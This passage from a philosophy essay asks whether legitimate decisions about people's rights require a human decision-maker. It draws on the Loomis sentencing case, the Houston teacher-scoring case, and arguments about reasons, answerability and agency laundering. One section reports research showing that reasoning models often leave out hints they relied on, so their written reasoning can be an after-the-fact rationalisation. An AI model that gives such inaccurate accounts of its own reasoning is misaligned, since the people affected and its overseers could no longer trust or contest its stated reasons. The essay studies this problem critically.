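Schauer's point defeats Binns's ideal taken literally, because if individual justice excludes all generalisation, humans cannot deliver it either. A weaker version, which forbids relying *only* on generalisations from other cases, avoids this objection. A reflex test draws on other pilots' results, but it also measures something about this pilot, who can train for it. A human who applies a generalisation can also sometimes see that it does not fit, as anyone who met the amputee would. This gives Binns a reason to prefer people to a program that reads a few fixed fields, but much less reason to prefer an official who sees only those fields.

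### Predictions that people can avoid

A pilot can improve slow reflexes but cannot avoid turning 60. This difference between what people can and cannot control is central for Jorgensen. She interprets the claim to be treated as an individual as a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. Officials must be able to justify the procedures of criminal law to each person subject to them, not just to the public on average. Other people's crimes do not weaken your claim against being searched or detained, even if those people belong to your demographic group. She calls this respecting the separateness of persons.

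Jorgensen accepts statistical prediction in criminal law under three conditions. First, people must be able to control the facts that officials use as predictors. This rules out race and gender, and also circumstances that people have little real chance of escaping, such as a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighbourhood. Second, officials must disclose which predictors they use, so that people can anticipate and challenge them. Third, where a predictor imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens.

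Police may worry that this openness will let criminals avoid the predictors while still committing the crimes. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if a predictor is loosely connected to the crime. Buying large quantities of ammonium nitrate fertiliser is a useful sign of bomb-making because a bomber needs explosives. If the police announce that they watch for such purchases, they may deter some bombers, and farmers will know to keep their receipts.

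Jorgensen concludes that her conditions rule out the most common uses of prediction in bail decisions and street policing, though perhaps not in fighting white-collar crime. Many of the facts that best predict street crime are measures of disadvantage, such as unemployment, low income and insecure housing. Machine learning that finds surprising correlations is even worse, because it links crime to characteristics that seemed harmless when people acquired them.

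Jorgensen's conditions could also make predictions less accurate. She reports that a crude formula using only date of birth and number of prior convictions outperformed COMPAS, which uses up to 137 features. Nobody can control their date of birth, so her conditions would remove one of the formula's two inputs. Eidelson would let a court consider a defendant's youth, provided that it also gave proper weight to what the defendant had done. They disagree because Eidelson is concerned with how officials form beliefs about people, and Jorgensen with who bears the burden when officials act on those beliefs. Her approach suits detention better, since defendants who spend months in jail can object to the jail time as well as to being misjudged. But she designed it for criminal law, and it offers little guidance about the loan.

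None of the three conditions requires a human to make the decision. The speed camera satisfies them, as it satisfied Fuller's test. Cash bail violates them however carefully a judge sets the amount: Jorgensen puts the typical sum at $10,000, while the median annual income of people jailed because they cannot post a bail bond is $15,109. Her account therefore does not support premise 2, since it treats careful human attention as neither necessary nor sufficient for treating someone as an individual.

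### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis's appeal required judges to decide what counts as an individualised sentence. His COMPAS report rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. His sentences totalled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

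Loomis argued that using COMPAS violated due process because its method was secret, it took gender into account, and it denied him an individualised sentence. On the last point, his lawyer argued in *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016) that the court had sentenced Loomis as a member of a hypothetical risk group. Rosenberg relied on the developer's own guide, which states that the scales can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". He did not dispute that COMPAS might be reliable.

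The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the scores. The justices accepted that a sentence determined by a score would raise a due process problem. They noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision could score medium or high for violence without ever committing a violent offence. But they held that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge more complete information and so helps to individualise the sentence. They expected judges to use discretion with each defendant, just as corrections staff were supposed to override scores that did not fit.

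Under the ruling, judges may use a score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report with a score must include written warnings, including that the scores rest on group data and that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing.

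Rosenberg's argument comes close to banning group statistics. The justices instead reasoned much as Lippert-Rasmussen would, treating a relevant statistic as one more piece of useful information. They also accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, whereas Jorgensen would exclude gender.

The restrictions are difficult to apply. When a defendant faces prison, asking whether supervision in the community would be safe is nearly the same as asking whether to imprison them. The trial judge mentioned the score when ruling out probation, yet the justices concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". They relied partly on his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Nobody can check that statement, and the judge himself may not have known whether it was true. The score may therefore have helped send Loomis to prison, and if it did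 not, its usefulness is unclear.

Under the justices' reasoning, a court could not jail someone on a risk score alone. But they objected to making a single group-based factor decisive, and did not have to consider software that weighs all the factors a judge would weigh.

### When a machine can read the whole file

Such software now exists. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, can read medical notes, letters and court transcripts as well as fixed fields. Given an assessor's notes, a model could easily detect that a question about foot problems makes no sense for an amputee. Jorgensen set aside systems that decide on all the evidence in a case, because she thought they raised very different problems from risk scores.

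In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the papers for a simulated war crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the newer GPT-5 applied the law correctly in every version of a road accident case, while human judges did so about half the time.

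The models read everything and still applied the rules strictly, which is good for consistency but may be bad for someone whose case the rule's drafters did not foresee. The judges' attention to the individual, however, led them to respond to personal details that should not have mattered. Because the personal details in the experiment were irrelevant, it does not show how well a model would handle details that matter, such as the reason for a gap in employment.

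A model that reads 400 pages satisfies Lippert-Rasmussen's definition better than an official who skims ten. It could also find and weigh the evidence of rehabilitation that Eidelson cares about. But it makes Jorgensen's demand for openness harder to meet, because people cannot anticipate what will count against them if anything in the file might. A published points system fails the amputee, but people can see from it what matters. Judges with wide discretion are unpredictable in the same way as the model.

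Binns could reply that the model is still generalising, and only giving its usual response to files that look like this one. Researchers can test this by changing one fact at a time. The result should change if the claimant was in hospital on the day of a missed appointment, but not if only the claimant's name is different. Researchers can run this test thousands of times on a model, but not on a judge, who would remember the first version. If the model responds correctly across a wide range of unusual cases, calling its method generalisation is no stronger an objection to it than to a judge.

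The file may still be incomplete, because it contains only what earlier officials thought worth writing down. Perhaps none of them asked why the claimant missed the appointment. A conscientious official can phone and ask, but an agency could also let a model question the claimant before the decision.

Anyone who objects to a model whose questions are good and whose output reflects every relevant detail needs a reason other than its use of statistics to judge people. Susienka has one, because her argument does not depend on the machine being wrong.

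## Being given the reasons that produced the decision

Suppose software reads a claimant's whole file and correctly ends her disability benefit. She could still object if the agency's letter gave no explanation. Many lawyers and philosophers think people are owed reasons when their rights are at stake. If only a human could give the kind of reasons they have in mind, that would support premise 2 even if machines made no mistakes and did not judge people by statistics.

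### Why people want reasons

In 2015, an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother Carmen wanted him to live in her apartment, and the building's manager screened him with a program called CrimSAFE. The program reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, but not what he had supposedly done or when. No court had convicted him of a crime. The manager turned him down without knowing the grounds.

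If Carmen Arroyo had known the reasons, she could have contested the record or pointed out that her son was no longer able to commit crimes. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues more generally that mistaken decisions are more likely to go unchallenged when nobody can see how they were made. Court appeals also rely on reasons. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) explains that appeal judges look for errors in the reasons a lower court gave, and that a court's failure to give any can itself be a ground of appeal.

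Reasons also help people plan. A rejected loan applicant who learns that her debts are too high can pay some off instead of guessing whether to save, wait or try another bank. Even people who can do nothing about a decision may want to understand what happened to them.

The philosopher John Tasioulas adds that reasons can show people that a judge took their arguments seriously, even if they lost. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, he borrows Plato's comparison of two kinds of doctor. One hurries between patients, prescribing whatever has worked before and explaining nothing. The other explains the illness, listens to the patient and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas thinks a machine-learning system resembles the hurried doctor, since it too learns by trial and error from past cases.

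How good the reasons have to be depends on why people are entitled to them. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish the value of challenging a decision to correct errors from its value as a form of respect for the person. If only errors matter, an agency could stop giving reasons once it had a cheaper way to catch mistakes, but if respect matters too, the claimant has a right to an explanation even when it won't change the decision.

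### Four questions about a machine's explanation

Tasioulas asks whether software could replace appeal judges without undermining the rule of law. His worries about its explanations amount to four questions:

1. Is an explanation available?
2. Can the person affected understand it?
3. Does it justify the decision, or only describe how the software produced it?
4. Did the justification bring about the decision, or did it come afterwards?

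An explanation may be unavailable because a company keeps its method secret to protect its business or stop people from gaming the system. With complex models, even the designers may not know why the software gave a particular result. If they do know, their explanation may be too technical to help anyone else, such as a benefits claimant who is handed a printout of a million numerical weights.

An explanation can also be clear without justifying the decision. Tasioulas mentions a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking whether there was snow in the picture. It was usually right, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. Lex Machina predicts the outcomes of American patent cases, apparently more accurately than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. A court that decided cases this way might nearly always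 pick the party with the better legal case, but the success of your opponent's law firm is not a reason why you should lose. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, concludes that the explanations people have moral grounds to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems.

The difference between correlation and justification is clearest when a decision-maker is applying law. But a lender is trying to predict repayment, so a statistic showing that people with similar debts often default is a reason to refuse a loan. Whether it is a good enough reason depends on whether it is acceptable to judge individuals by what other people did, which is disputed. Tasioulas's question about justification therefore rules out Lex Machina as a judge, but not every credit score.

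Tasioulas's question about causes is the hardest to answer. Imagine that software ends a benefit because of a claimant's postcode, and a second program writes a letter giving a missed appointment as the reason. If missing an appointment is a lawful ground for ending the benefit, the letter justifies the decision without explaining why it was made. Tasioulas calls such a justification "a fool's gold version perhaps" of what people are owed, because the decision matches the law only by coincidence.

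In practice, people also cannot use reasons to plan or to contest a decision if those reasons had nothing to do with the result. The claimant may turn up to every future appointment and still lose the benefit. Her appeal will concern the appointment, so nobody will look into the postcode.

This can already happen. Brazil's INACIA system, which Metikoš and van Domselaar describe, uses a language model to sort cases for review into categories such as "grounded in law" and "not grounded in law". The model is instructed to choose a category first and then give specific reasons for it. Those reasons may be good, but because they come after the choice, they may not have influenced it.

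### Judging the opinion instead of the process

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh thinks none of this matters if the opinions are good enough. He proposes a Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam hammer. In the version for lawyers, ten lawyers and a computer program write briefs on the same issues, and a panel of retired judges picks the most persuasive briefs without knowing who wrote them.

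The version for judges works the same way, except that the contestants write judicial opinions. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as those of human judges, Volokh would let it decide cases. He compares this to promotion at a law firm, where partners check a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust his or her judgement enough to stop. He adds that replacing judges in American courts should generally require a constitutional amendment, so he does not treat skill alone as a source of authority.

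Volokh tests for persuasion because lawyers often disagree about the correct answer. In ordinary litigation, the side that persuades the judge wins, even if nobody can prove that side was right. He expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to skilled advocates. For disputes about facts, he would use a stricter test, in which the contestants watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know the truth.

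Volokh expects machine judges to give more written reasons than human judges, who often issue one-line rulings, because people would have no other basis for trusting a machine. But he requires only that the reasons support the decision, whether or not they produced it.

Tasioulas replies that we often care how someone reaches a decision as well as what they decide. For example, you have reason to choose your own spouse even if your parents would choose better. This comparison is weak because you make that choice yourself, whereas a litigant does not make the decision in either kind of court.

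A more serious problem is that a good writer can defend either side of a close case. Suppose a program decides close cases against litigants with foreign names and writes an excellent opinion each time. Every opinion might persuade the panel, because the bias would show only in the pattern of results. The organisers could look for the bias by changing the names and rerunning the cases, but they would be testing the process, which Volokh says they need not do.

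One of Volokh's designs partly solves the problem. The software would write the best opinion for each possible outcome, score the opinions for persuasiveness and choose the outcome whose opinion scored highest. The strength of the arguments would then help determine who wins. But the score is a prediction of what will convince readers, so an opinion might win by leaving out evidence that weakens it. The panel could notice the omission only if it had the whole file.

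### What the decision-maker has to know

Volokh and Tasioulas both focus on the reasons that people receive, while Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, focus on what the decision-maker must do before deciding. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, that automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and that this counts heavily against using opaque systems.

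These duties concern both evidence and action. On evidence, *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. The practical duties concern how the decision-maker gets from the evidence to a decision, including the choice of a decision rule and what the article calls "agential consideration".

When a lender assesses the borrower who went bankrupt at 19 and then paid every bill for ten years, it has to know whether its software took those ten years into account and whether the software used the borrower's race. If the lender cannot find out, it cannot know whether it has given the borrower due consideration, however polite and plausible its letter is. This is why opacity can be wrong even when the applicant never asks for an explanation. It also means the lender could do its duty by studying and testing its software,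 without a loan officer reading each application.

### The Houston teachers

A software company, SAS, calculated the teachers' EVAAS scores that the Houston school district refused to correct, and it treated the method as a trade secret. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how the scores were calculated.

The software compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 got the worst rating, so a small difference in the standard error could change a teacher's rating. A teacher with a result of −3 would score −1.99 if the standard error was 1.51, but −2.01 if it was 1.49. Teachers could not calculate the result or the standard error themselves.

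According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the school district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective and evaluated principals on whether it met this goal. Between 20 and 25 percent of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

Humans were supposed to decide these cases, and under Texas law a teacher facing dismissal could have a representative, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses before a hearing examiner. The teachers argued that these rights were useless if they could not check the score, and the judge, Stephen Smith, agreed. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court overturned the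 dismissals.

Smith thought the teachers were worse off in one respect. A second laboratory can retest a urine sample, but the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with far more access to the computer code than a teacher would get. And because the scores were interdependent, a teacher would need everyone's data to be sure her own score was right.

The district replied that a hearing examiner could disregard the score. Smith did not find this credible, because the district used the scores to identify ineffective teachers. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, but he reasoned that a public agency should stop using a secret method if it cannot use it fairly.

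The ruling allowed one claim to go to trial, that teachers had no fair chance to challenge their scores. Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that it was irrational to use EVAAS at all, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Under his reasoning, teachers had a right to check that the software had calculated their scores correctly, but not to a score that measured good teaching. A published formula could meet that standard and still leave Tasioulas's question about justification unanswered.

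In October 2017 the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge (Ravitch, *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said this effectively ended the practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the ruling's standards.

The hearing examiners were human but could not check the scores, while a fully automated system that published its formula and data would have let the teachers check everything. The case therefore counts against the view that a human decision-maker ensures people get reasons.

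### Human reasons can be false too

People also misreport why they decide things. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Nobody can check the Loomis judge's statement about his own reasoning. In Posner and Saran's experiment, sympathy influenced the judges, and an opinion that cited only the law would have concealed that influence.

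Juries convict people of serious crimes without giving reasons. Anyone who thinks that unexplained decisions about rights are always illegitimate has to say the same of jury verdicts or explain what makes them different.

This objection shows that we cannot assume a human's stated reasons are the real ones, but it does not show that false reasons are harmless. A false explanation in a letter about a missed appointment misleads the claimant whether a program or an official wrote it, so perhaps we should demand more of officials rather than less of software.

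There may also be grounds for demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people, as *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021) argues for some situations. An official's hidden prejudice affects only that official's cases, but a hidden flaw in a national benefits program can affect every claimant. A program is also easier to test than an official, so an agency has less excuse for not knowing what drives the program's results.

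In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) offer a subtler defence of human reasons, pointing out that having to give reasons affects people before they decide. An official who must write a defensible letter may slow down, look at the file again and abandon a conclusion she cannot support. This benefit does not require her to know her own motives perfectly.

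Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations from a machine cannot work in this way, because there is no human decision-maker for them to influence. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, protecting people's ability to challenge them, respecting human agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. In their view, machine explanations given to the people affected serve only the last purpose well. That is dangerous because a convincing explanation can persuade people to accept a decision they should challenge.

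The danger is real, but the argument is strongest for software that makes a prediction first and has an explanation added afterwards. A program that had to discard any outcome it could not defend, as in Volokh's design, would be subject to something like the pressure on the official. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering might be too, provided the reasoning affects the answer.

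### Does a model's written reasoning drive its answers?

Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. They call it faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer.

In a common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints in less than 20 percent of the cases where they had used them.

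A benefits file can also contain hints, such as an earlier official's note that the claimant seemed to be lying. A model could follow that note but explain its decision with several careful paragraphs about a missed appointment.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, in which researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning, replace it with meaningless filler, or make the model answer without it. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably was not needed. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), whatever matters in the question should reach the answer only through the written reasoning.

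Reading a stated chain of reasoning cannot show whether it produced the decision. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a chain of reasoning can be consistent at every step and still be an explanation after the fact. This is a problem for Volokh's panel of retired judges, who may be excellent at spotting a bad argument but cannot tell from a good one whether it determined the result.

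Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than their counterparts without such training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't get the answer without it. On other questions it can be "performative", meaning that it continues long after the model has reached an answer. So the reasoning is probably more trustworthy when a model works out someone's eligibility from three years of irregular earnings than when it judges whether that person is credible, which it might do without any intermediate steps.

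Developers can also train models to be more faithful, using methods such as the one in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). The low figure for hints comes from models that have since been replaced, so it should not be read as a fixed limit. But it is a good reason to test a model's account of itself before accepting it.

*Position* (2026) describes testing a model by changing the facts that its reasoning treats as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If an agency sends a letter blaming a missed appointment for the end of a benefit, it can run the file again with the appointment kept. If the benefit still ends, the letter may be misleading.

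The test has limits. If a claimant missed an appointment and also earned too much, correcting either fact alone would not change the decision, even though both are genuine reasons for it. Showing that the appointment mattered also doesn't rule out the hostile note as a reason. To check, the agency would have to remove the note as well, and it cannot try every possible change.

### Which demands need a human

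The speed camera meets all four of Tasioulas's demands. The driver can see the limit, the recorded speed and the rule, and the recorded speed triggered the fine. Tasioulas accepts that older software with rules written in ordinary language might overcome his worries about explanation.

A lender's software can also give an applicant the reasons for its decision if the lender chooses a method it can explain. The software could list the facts that counted against her and show how much less debt would have changed the decision. She could then check the facts and act on the advice. A secret score gives her no reasons even if a loan officer signs the letter, just as the building manager's involvement did not help Carmen Arroyo.

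If software decided to detain a defendant, disclosing every factor behind the risk score would let the defendant correct mistakes, but it would not justify the detention. If the score depends on age or unemployment, a clear explanation only makes it easier to object to detaining someone for those reasons. The same objection would apply to a judge who relied on those factors.

The disability benefit is the most difficult case, because deciding whether someone is "unable to work" requires judgement. A language model could respond to each of the claimant's arguments, and the agency could test whether a stronger medical report would have changed the result. That would give her some evidence that her arguments could make a difference. The agency could not promise that the letter contained every influence on the decision, whether a model or an official had made it.

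People use reasons to understand a decision, contest it or plan around it, and none of these uses requires a human to have made the decision. A claimant may also want to know that her arguments were considered. A machine can satisfy her if she means that they could have changed the outcome. If she means that a person thought about them, only a person can satisfy her, and she is asking for more than reasons. Tasioulas thinks she is right to ask for this, because a machine cannot commit itself to a decision and answer for it.

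## Being judged by someone who can answer for the decision

Tasioulas's point that a machine cannot answer for a decision suggests the strongest version of premise 2, which requires a moral agent however good the machine becomes. Weaker versions rely on flaws that engineers can fix, such as software's failure to notice that a question makes no sense for an amputee. The strongest version compares deciding about someone's rights to making a promise. A vending machine that prints "we promise to refund you" has promised nothing, even if it always pays, because a promise needs somebody whom others can hold to it. Likewise, an official who ends a benefit or sends a person to prison expects that person to accept the decision as binding. On this view, nobody can fairly expect that unless they can answer for the decision in return.

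### Answerability

Tasioulas describes three commitments that a good judge makes. The judge accepts the law as a source of reasons for herself and the litigants, undertakes to decide as the law requires, and stands by her decision as the one the law requires in this case. She could have refused at any point, for example by resigning from a court that enforces laws she finds intolerable. Because she made the commitments after weighing the reasons for and against them, the litigants and the public can ask her to answer for them.

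He argues that a machine cannot step back in this way and ask whether it should support the legal system at all. He thinks this is also true of the far more capable machines that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, because intelligence in Russell's sense is only skill at reaching a goal. Such a machine could find ingenious ways to make paper clips without ever asking whether the world needs more of them.

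Tasioulas thinks answerability is valuable in itself, whether or not it improves decisions. He says that litigants who lose may think the ruling badly wrong and still value having a judge who thought about the law and took responsibility, and that some people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. Volokh, by contrast, thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility matter only because they lead to sound and fair decisions, so nothing is lost if a machine decides better without them.

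People who go to court expecting to lose may have other motives, such as getting their story on the public record, and a court run by software could keep a record too. A wrongful conviction supports Tasioulas's argument better. Even after the state frees an innocent prisoner, corrects the record and pays compensation, the prisoner may want the judge to admit the mistake. Software could print an admission, but it would mean no more than the vending machine's promise.

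### Reciprocity

Tasioulas also argues that the rule of law creates reciprocity between officials and citizens, in that both use the same capacity to act for reasons and recognise it in each other. A driver slows down because the limit is 30, and a magistrate fines people who don't because the limit is 30. A trial turns this into a kind of conversation, in which the parties argue that they kept the law and the judge's reasons show that she has considered their arguments. A speed camera also responds to the limit, but without recognising it as a reason.

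Judges and litigants share this capacity as human beings, and usually also as members of the same political community with its own law. Tasioulas sees the jury as a way of including citizens without legal training. He accepts that reciprocity can lose its value, perhaps entirely, if the law is grossly unjust or officials keep departing from it. The Australian appeal judge Kristina Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, adds that where politics influences a court, even an honest judge's reasons may not reflect everything that led to the decision. She thinks AI might have advantages there, although a government could influence the software too.

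Juries are a problem for the argument from answerability, as they are for the demand for reasons, because jurors don't have to defend their verdict to the defendant. Anyone who wants to defend juries but reject automated decisions therefore needs a different argument. Stern infers from the public's acceptance of juries that the trouble with automated decisions may be the absence of a "human and moral framework" rather than a lack of explanation.

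### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be liable to suffer the effects of such decisions, a condition they call role-reversibility. They do not rely on the common defence that humans catch disastrous errors that machines miss, because they expected it to weaken as technology improved. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that another jury could one day try the juror, and this makes the verdict part of a community's rule over itself. A machine does not meet this condition because it cannot go to prison. They would judge whether a legal system is ready for robot judges by whether it also has robot defendants.

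Real courts only loosely meet the standard that judges be able to change places with the people they judge. An immigration judge who is a citizen can order deportations but cannot be deported herself, and a youth court judge will never again be the defendant's age. Many human judges would fail the standard if it required a realistic chance of changing places. If a remote possibility is enough, it is hard to see how the standard benefits the defendant.

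Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, reply in effect that defendants gain the possibility of mercy. They say that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Some of what people call mercy can be written into rules. Tasioulas notes that sentencing guidelines may treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency, and software could apply such a guideline. But when software decides the sentence, there is no judge who would be justified in imposing the full sentence and chooses not to. That kind of mercy also has a drawback, because sympathy can sway judges where it is legally irrelevant, as it did in the simulated war crimes appeal. If judges are merciful because they can imagine being in the defendant's place, they will probably show more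 mercy to defendants who resemble them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, people who have to live under their own rules have a reason not to make cruel ones. Software has no privileges to protect, but the people who commission it may. A minister who approves software for ending disability benefits could become disabled and have their own benefits decided by it, so a legislature could achieve much of the purpose of role-reversibility by making everyone who approves a system subject to its decisions. The defendant would still lose something, because nobody would look at their particular case and imagine being in their place.

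### A machine that rules exactly as a good judge would

Suppose a court has an excellent judge and a machine that, given the same file and the same hearing, always reaches the same result as she does and writes the same opinion, word for word. The reasons in the opinion determine what the machine decides. One day the judge is ill, so the machine hears a woman's appeal against the loss of her disability benefit and rejects it.

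This is less far-fetched than it sounds, given how well GPT-4o applied precedent in Posner and Saran's experiment.

The claimant gets the same result the judge would have given her, with reasons she can check and use in a further appeal. Her arguments had the same chance of success, since anything that would have persuaded the judge would also have changed the machine's ruling. Her only possible complaint is that no person decided she should lose.

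When the judge writes "I find that the claimant can work", she commits herself to that finding, and people can later ask her whether she still believes it. When the machine generates the same sentence, nobody makes that commitment, and nobody who might one day need the benefit has thought about what losing it would mean.

It is hard to say how much this matters. If the court never told the claimant who wrote the opinion, she could not find out by reading it. She may still have lost something, because people can have good reason to care about things they cannot detect, such as whether a friend's affection is sincere. But the only additional thing she could do with the judge's opinion is ask the judge to defend it, and judges rarely discuss their rulings with the people who lost. Many legal systems also do not let people sue judges over honest mistakes.

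Lawyers often describe what is missing as dignity. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley argues that if courts interpret the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights in the light of human dignity, it strongly suggests keeping human judges, because people risk being dehumanised when no human hears or judges them. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, distinguish the dignity that every human has, which others can disrespect but not reduce, from the social standing of an office. They think AI mainly threatens the second, partly by taking over the reason-giving that earns judges respect. The claimant's complaint has to concern disrespect towards her, which is separate from the complaint of a judge who feels like a cog because software does the thinking.

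The psychologist Mandeep Dhami says that offenders she has worked with would rather be judged by a human than by an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something of real value, but he leaves open how much accuracy is worth giving up for it.

If this value belongs to the person being judged, perhaps that person should choose between a human and a machine. A claimant might prefer the machine because it is quicker, or because the local judges have a reputation for disbelieving people like her. It would be odd to call the decision illegitimate when she had asked for a machine to make it. Role-reversibility is different because it concerns how citizens govern one another, so a single litigant may have no right to waive it.

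The thought experiment gives us reason to think that the machine's decision lacks something worth having, which is a weaker conclusion than premise 2. Under premise 2, a decision made without a moral agent fails to treat her as a moral agent at all, and the argument's conclusion is that such a decision is illegitimate. Tasioulas does not go that far. He accepts that greater consistency and efficiency might outweigh what is missing, and wants people to settle the question separately for each area of law.

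He also expects critics to say that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real ones may be inscrutable and hard to hold to account. He replies that human judging at least makes answerability possible, which gives people something to hope for. This reply is more convincing for the appeal judges he writes about than for junior officials. A benefits officer who has a few minutes for each file and orders to follow the manual can hardly answer for the result as her own decision, although she can still refuse to sign it.

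### Answering for a system

Although a machine judge cannot answer for its decisions, people chose to install it, selected its training data and decided how to test it, and they can answer for those choices. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point", but he distinguishes answering for a system from answering for one decision. People who adopt a system answer for it to everyone it affects, as a group, and often did not foresee what it would do in a particular case, whereas a human judge answers to one person for one decision.

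If the claimant confronts the head of the benefits agency, the head can tell her that the software makes fewer mistakes than officials did, that the agency tested it carefully, and that staff will correct any errors. These are good answers to the question of why the agency uses the software, but they don't answer "Why did you decide that I can work?", because nobody at the agency decided that. The head could read the claimant's file now and take a position on it, but then a person would be considering her case.

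The difference between answering for a rule and answering for a decision made under it matters less when the rule leaves little to judge. If a legislature sets a speed limit and a reliable camera measures a car's speed, the people who answer for the limit and the camera answer for nearly everything that determines the fine. But when a rule ends benefits for anyone "able to work", most of the judgement has to be made in each case. Officials who answer only for that rule don't answer for the judgement about whether a particular claimant can work, which claimants are most likely to dispute.

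Some philosophers doubt that anyone can answer even for the system. Trystan Goetze explains why in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA. On the usual view, people are responsible for something only if they controlled what they did and were in a position to know what they were doing. Nobody may be in direct control of an automated decision, and sometimes nobody can predict it. Also, large teams build and run these systems, so each member's contribution may be tiny. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. According to a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, computers must never make management decisions because "a computer can never be held accountable."

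Goetze wants designers and operators to take responsibility anyway, as parents do when their child damages something. The parents may not be to blame, but they apologise, explain and put things right. Likewise, a lender and its software developers should explain the software's decisions, apologise for its errors, and replace it if they cannot explain those decisions. An organisation that did all this would treat people better than many human bureaucracies do, but it would still be answering for the software's behaviour rather than for a judgement made by one of its staff.

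### Agency laundering

Institutions can also use software to avoid answering for what they do. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their example, a business owner wants to replace older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend this, then points to the consultant's report when the employees find out. Whether or not she was right to dismiss them, she has hidden her part in the decision by presenting the consultant as a neutral expert.

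They define agency laundering by four conditions:

1. Someone has authority over an action, both officially and in practice.
2. They give another person or process practical authority over it.
3. They present its conclusions as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. They thereby obscure their own authority.

The Houston school district deferred to teachers' EVAAS scores and repeatedly described the software as rigorous, complex and reliable. Rubel and colleagues think this praise drew attention away from the district's own choice to dismiss teachers for results they might not have caused.

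The Loomis case is less clear, because the trial judge also gave other grounds for the sentence. Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin Supreme Court's restrictions made laundering harder, since a judge who has to explain those other grounds cannot attribute the whole decision to the software.

Agency laundering differs from a responsibility gap because someone is responsible for the decision. But belief in such gaps can make laundering easier, because officials can say that no one controlled the software even though they chose it, set its threshold and could have switched it off.

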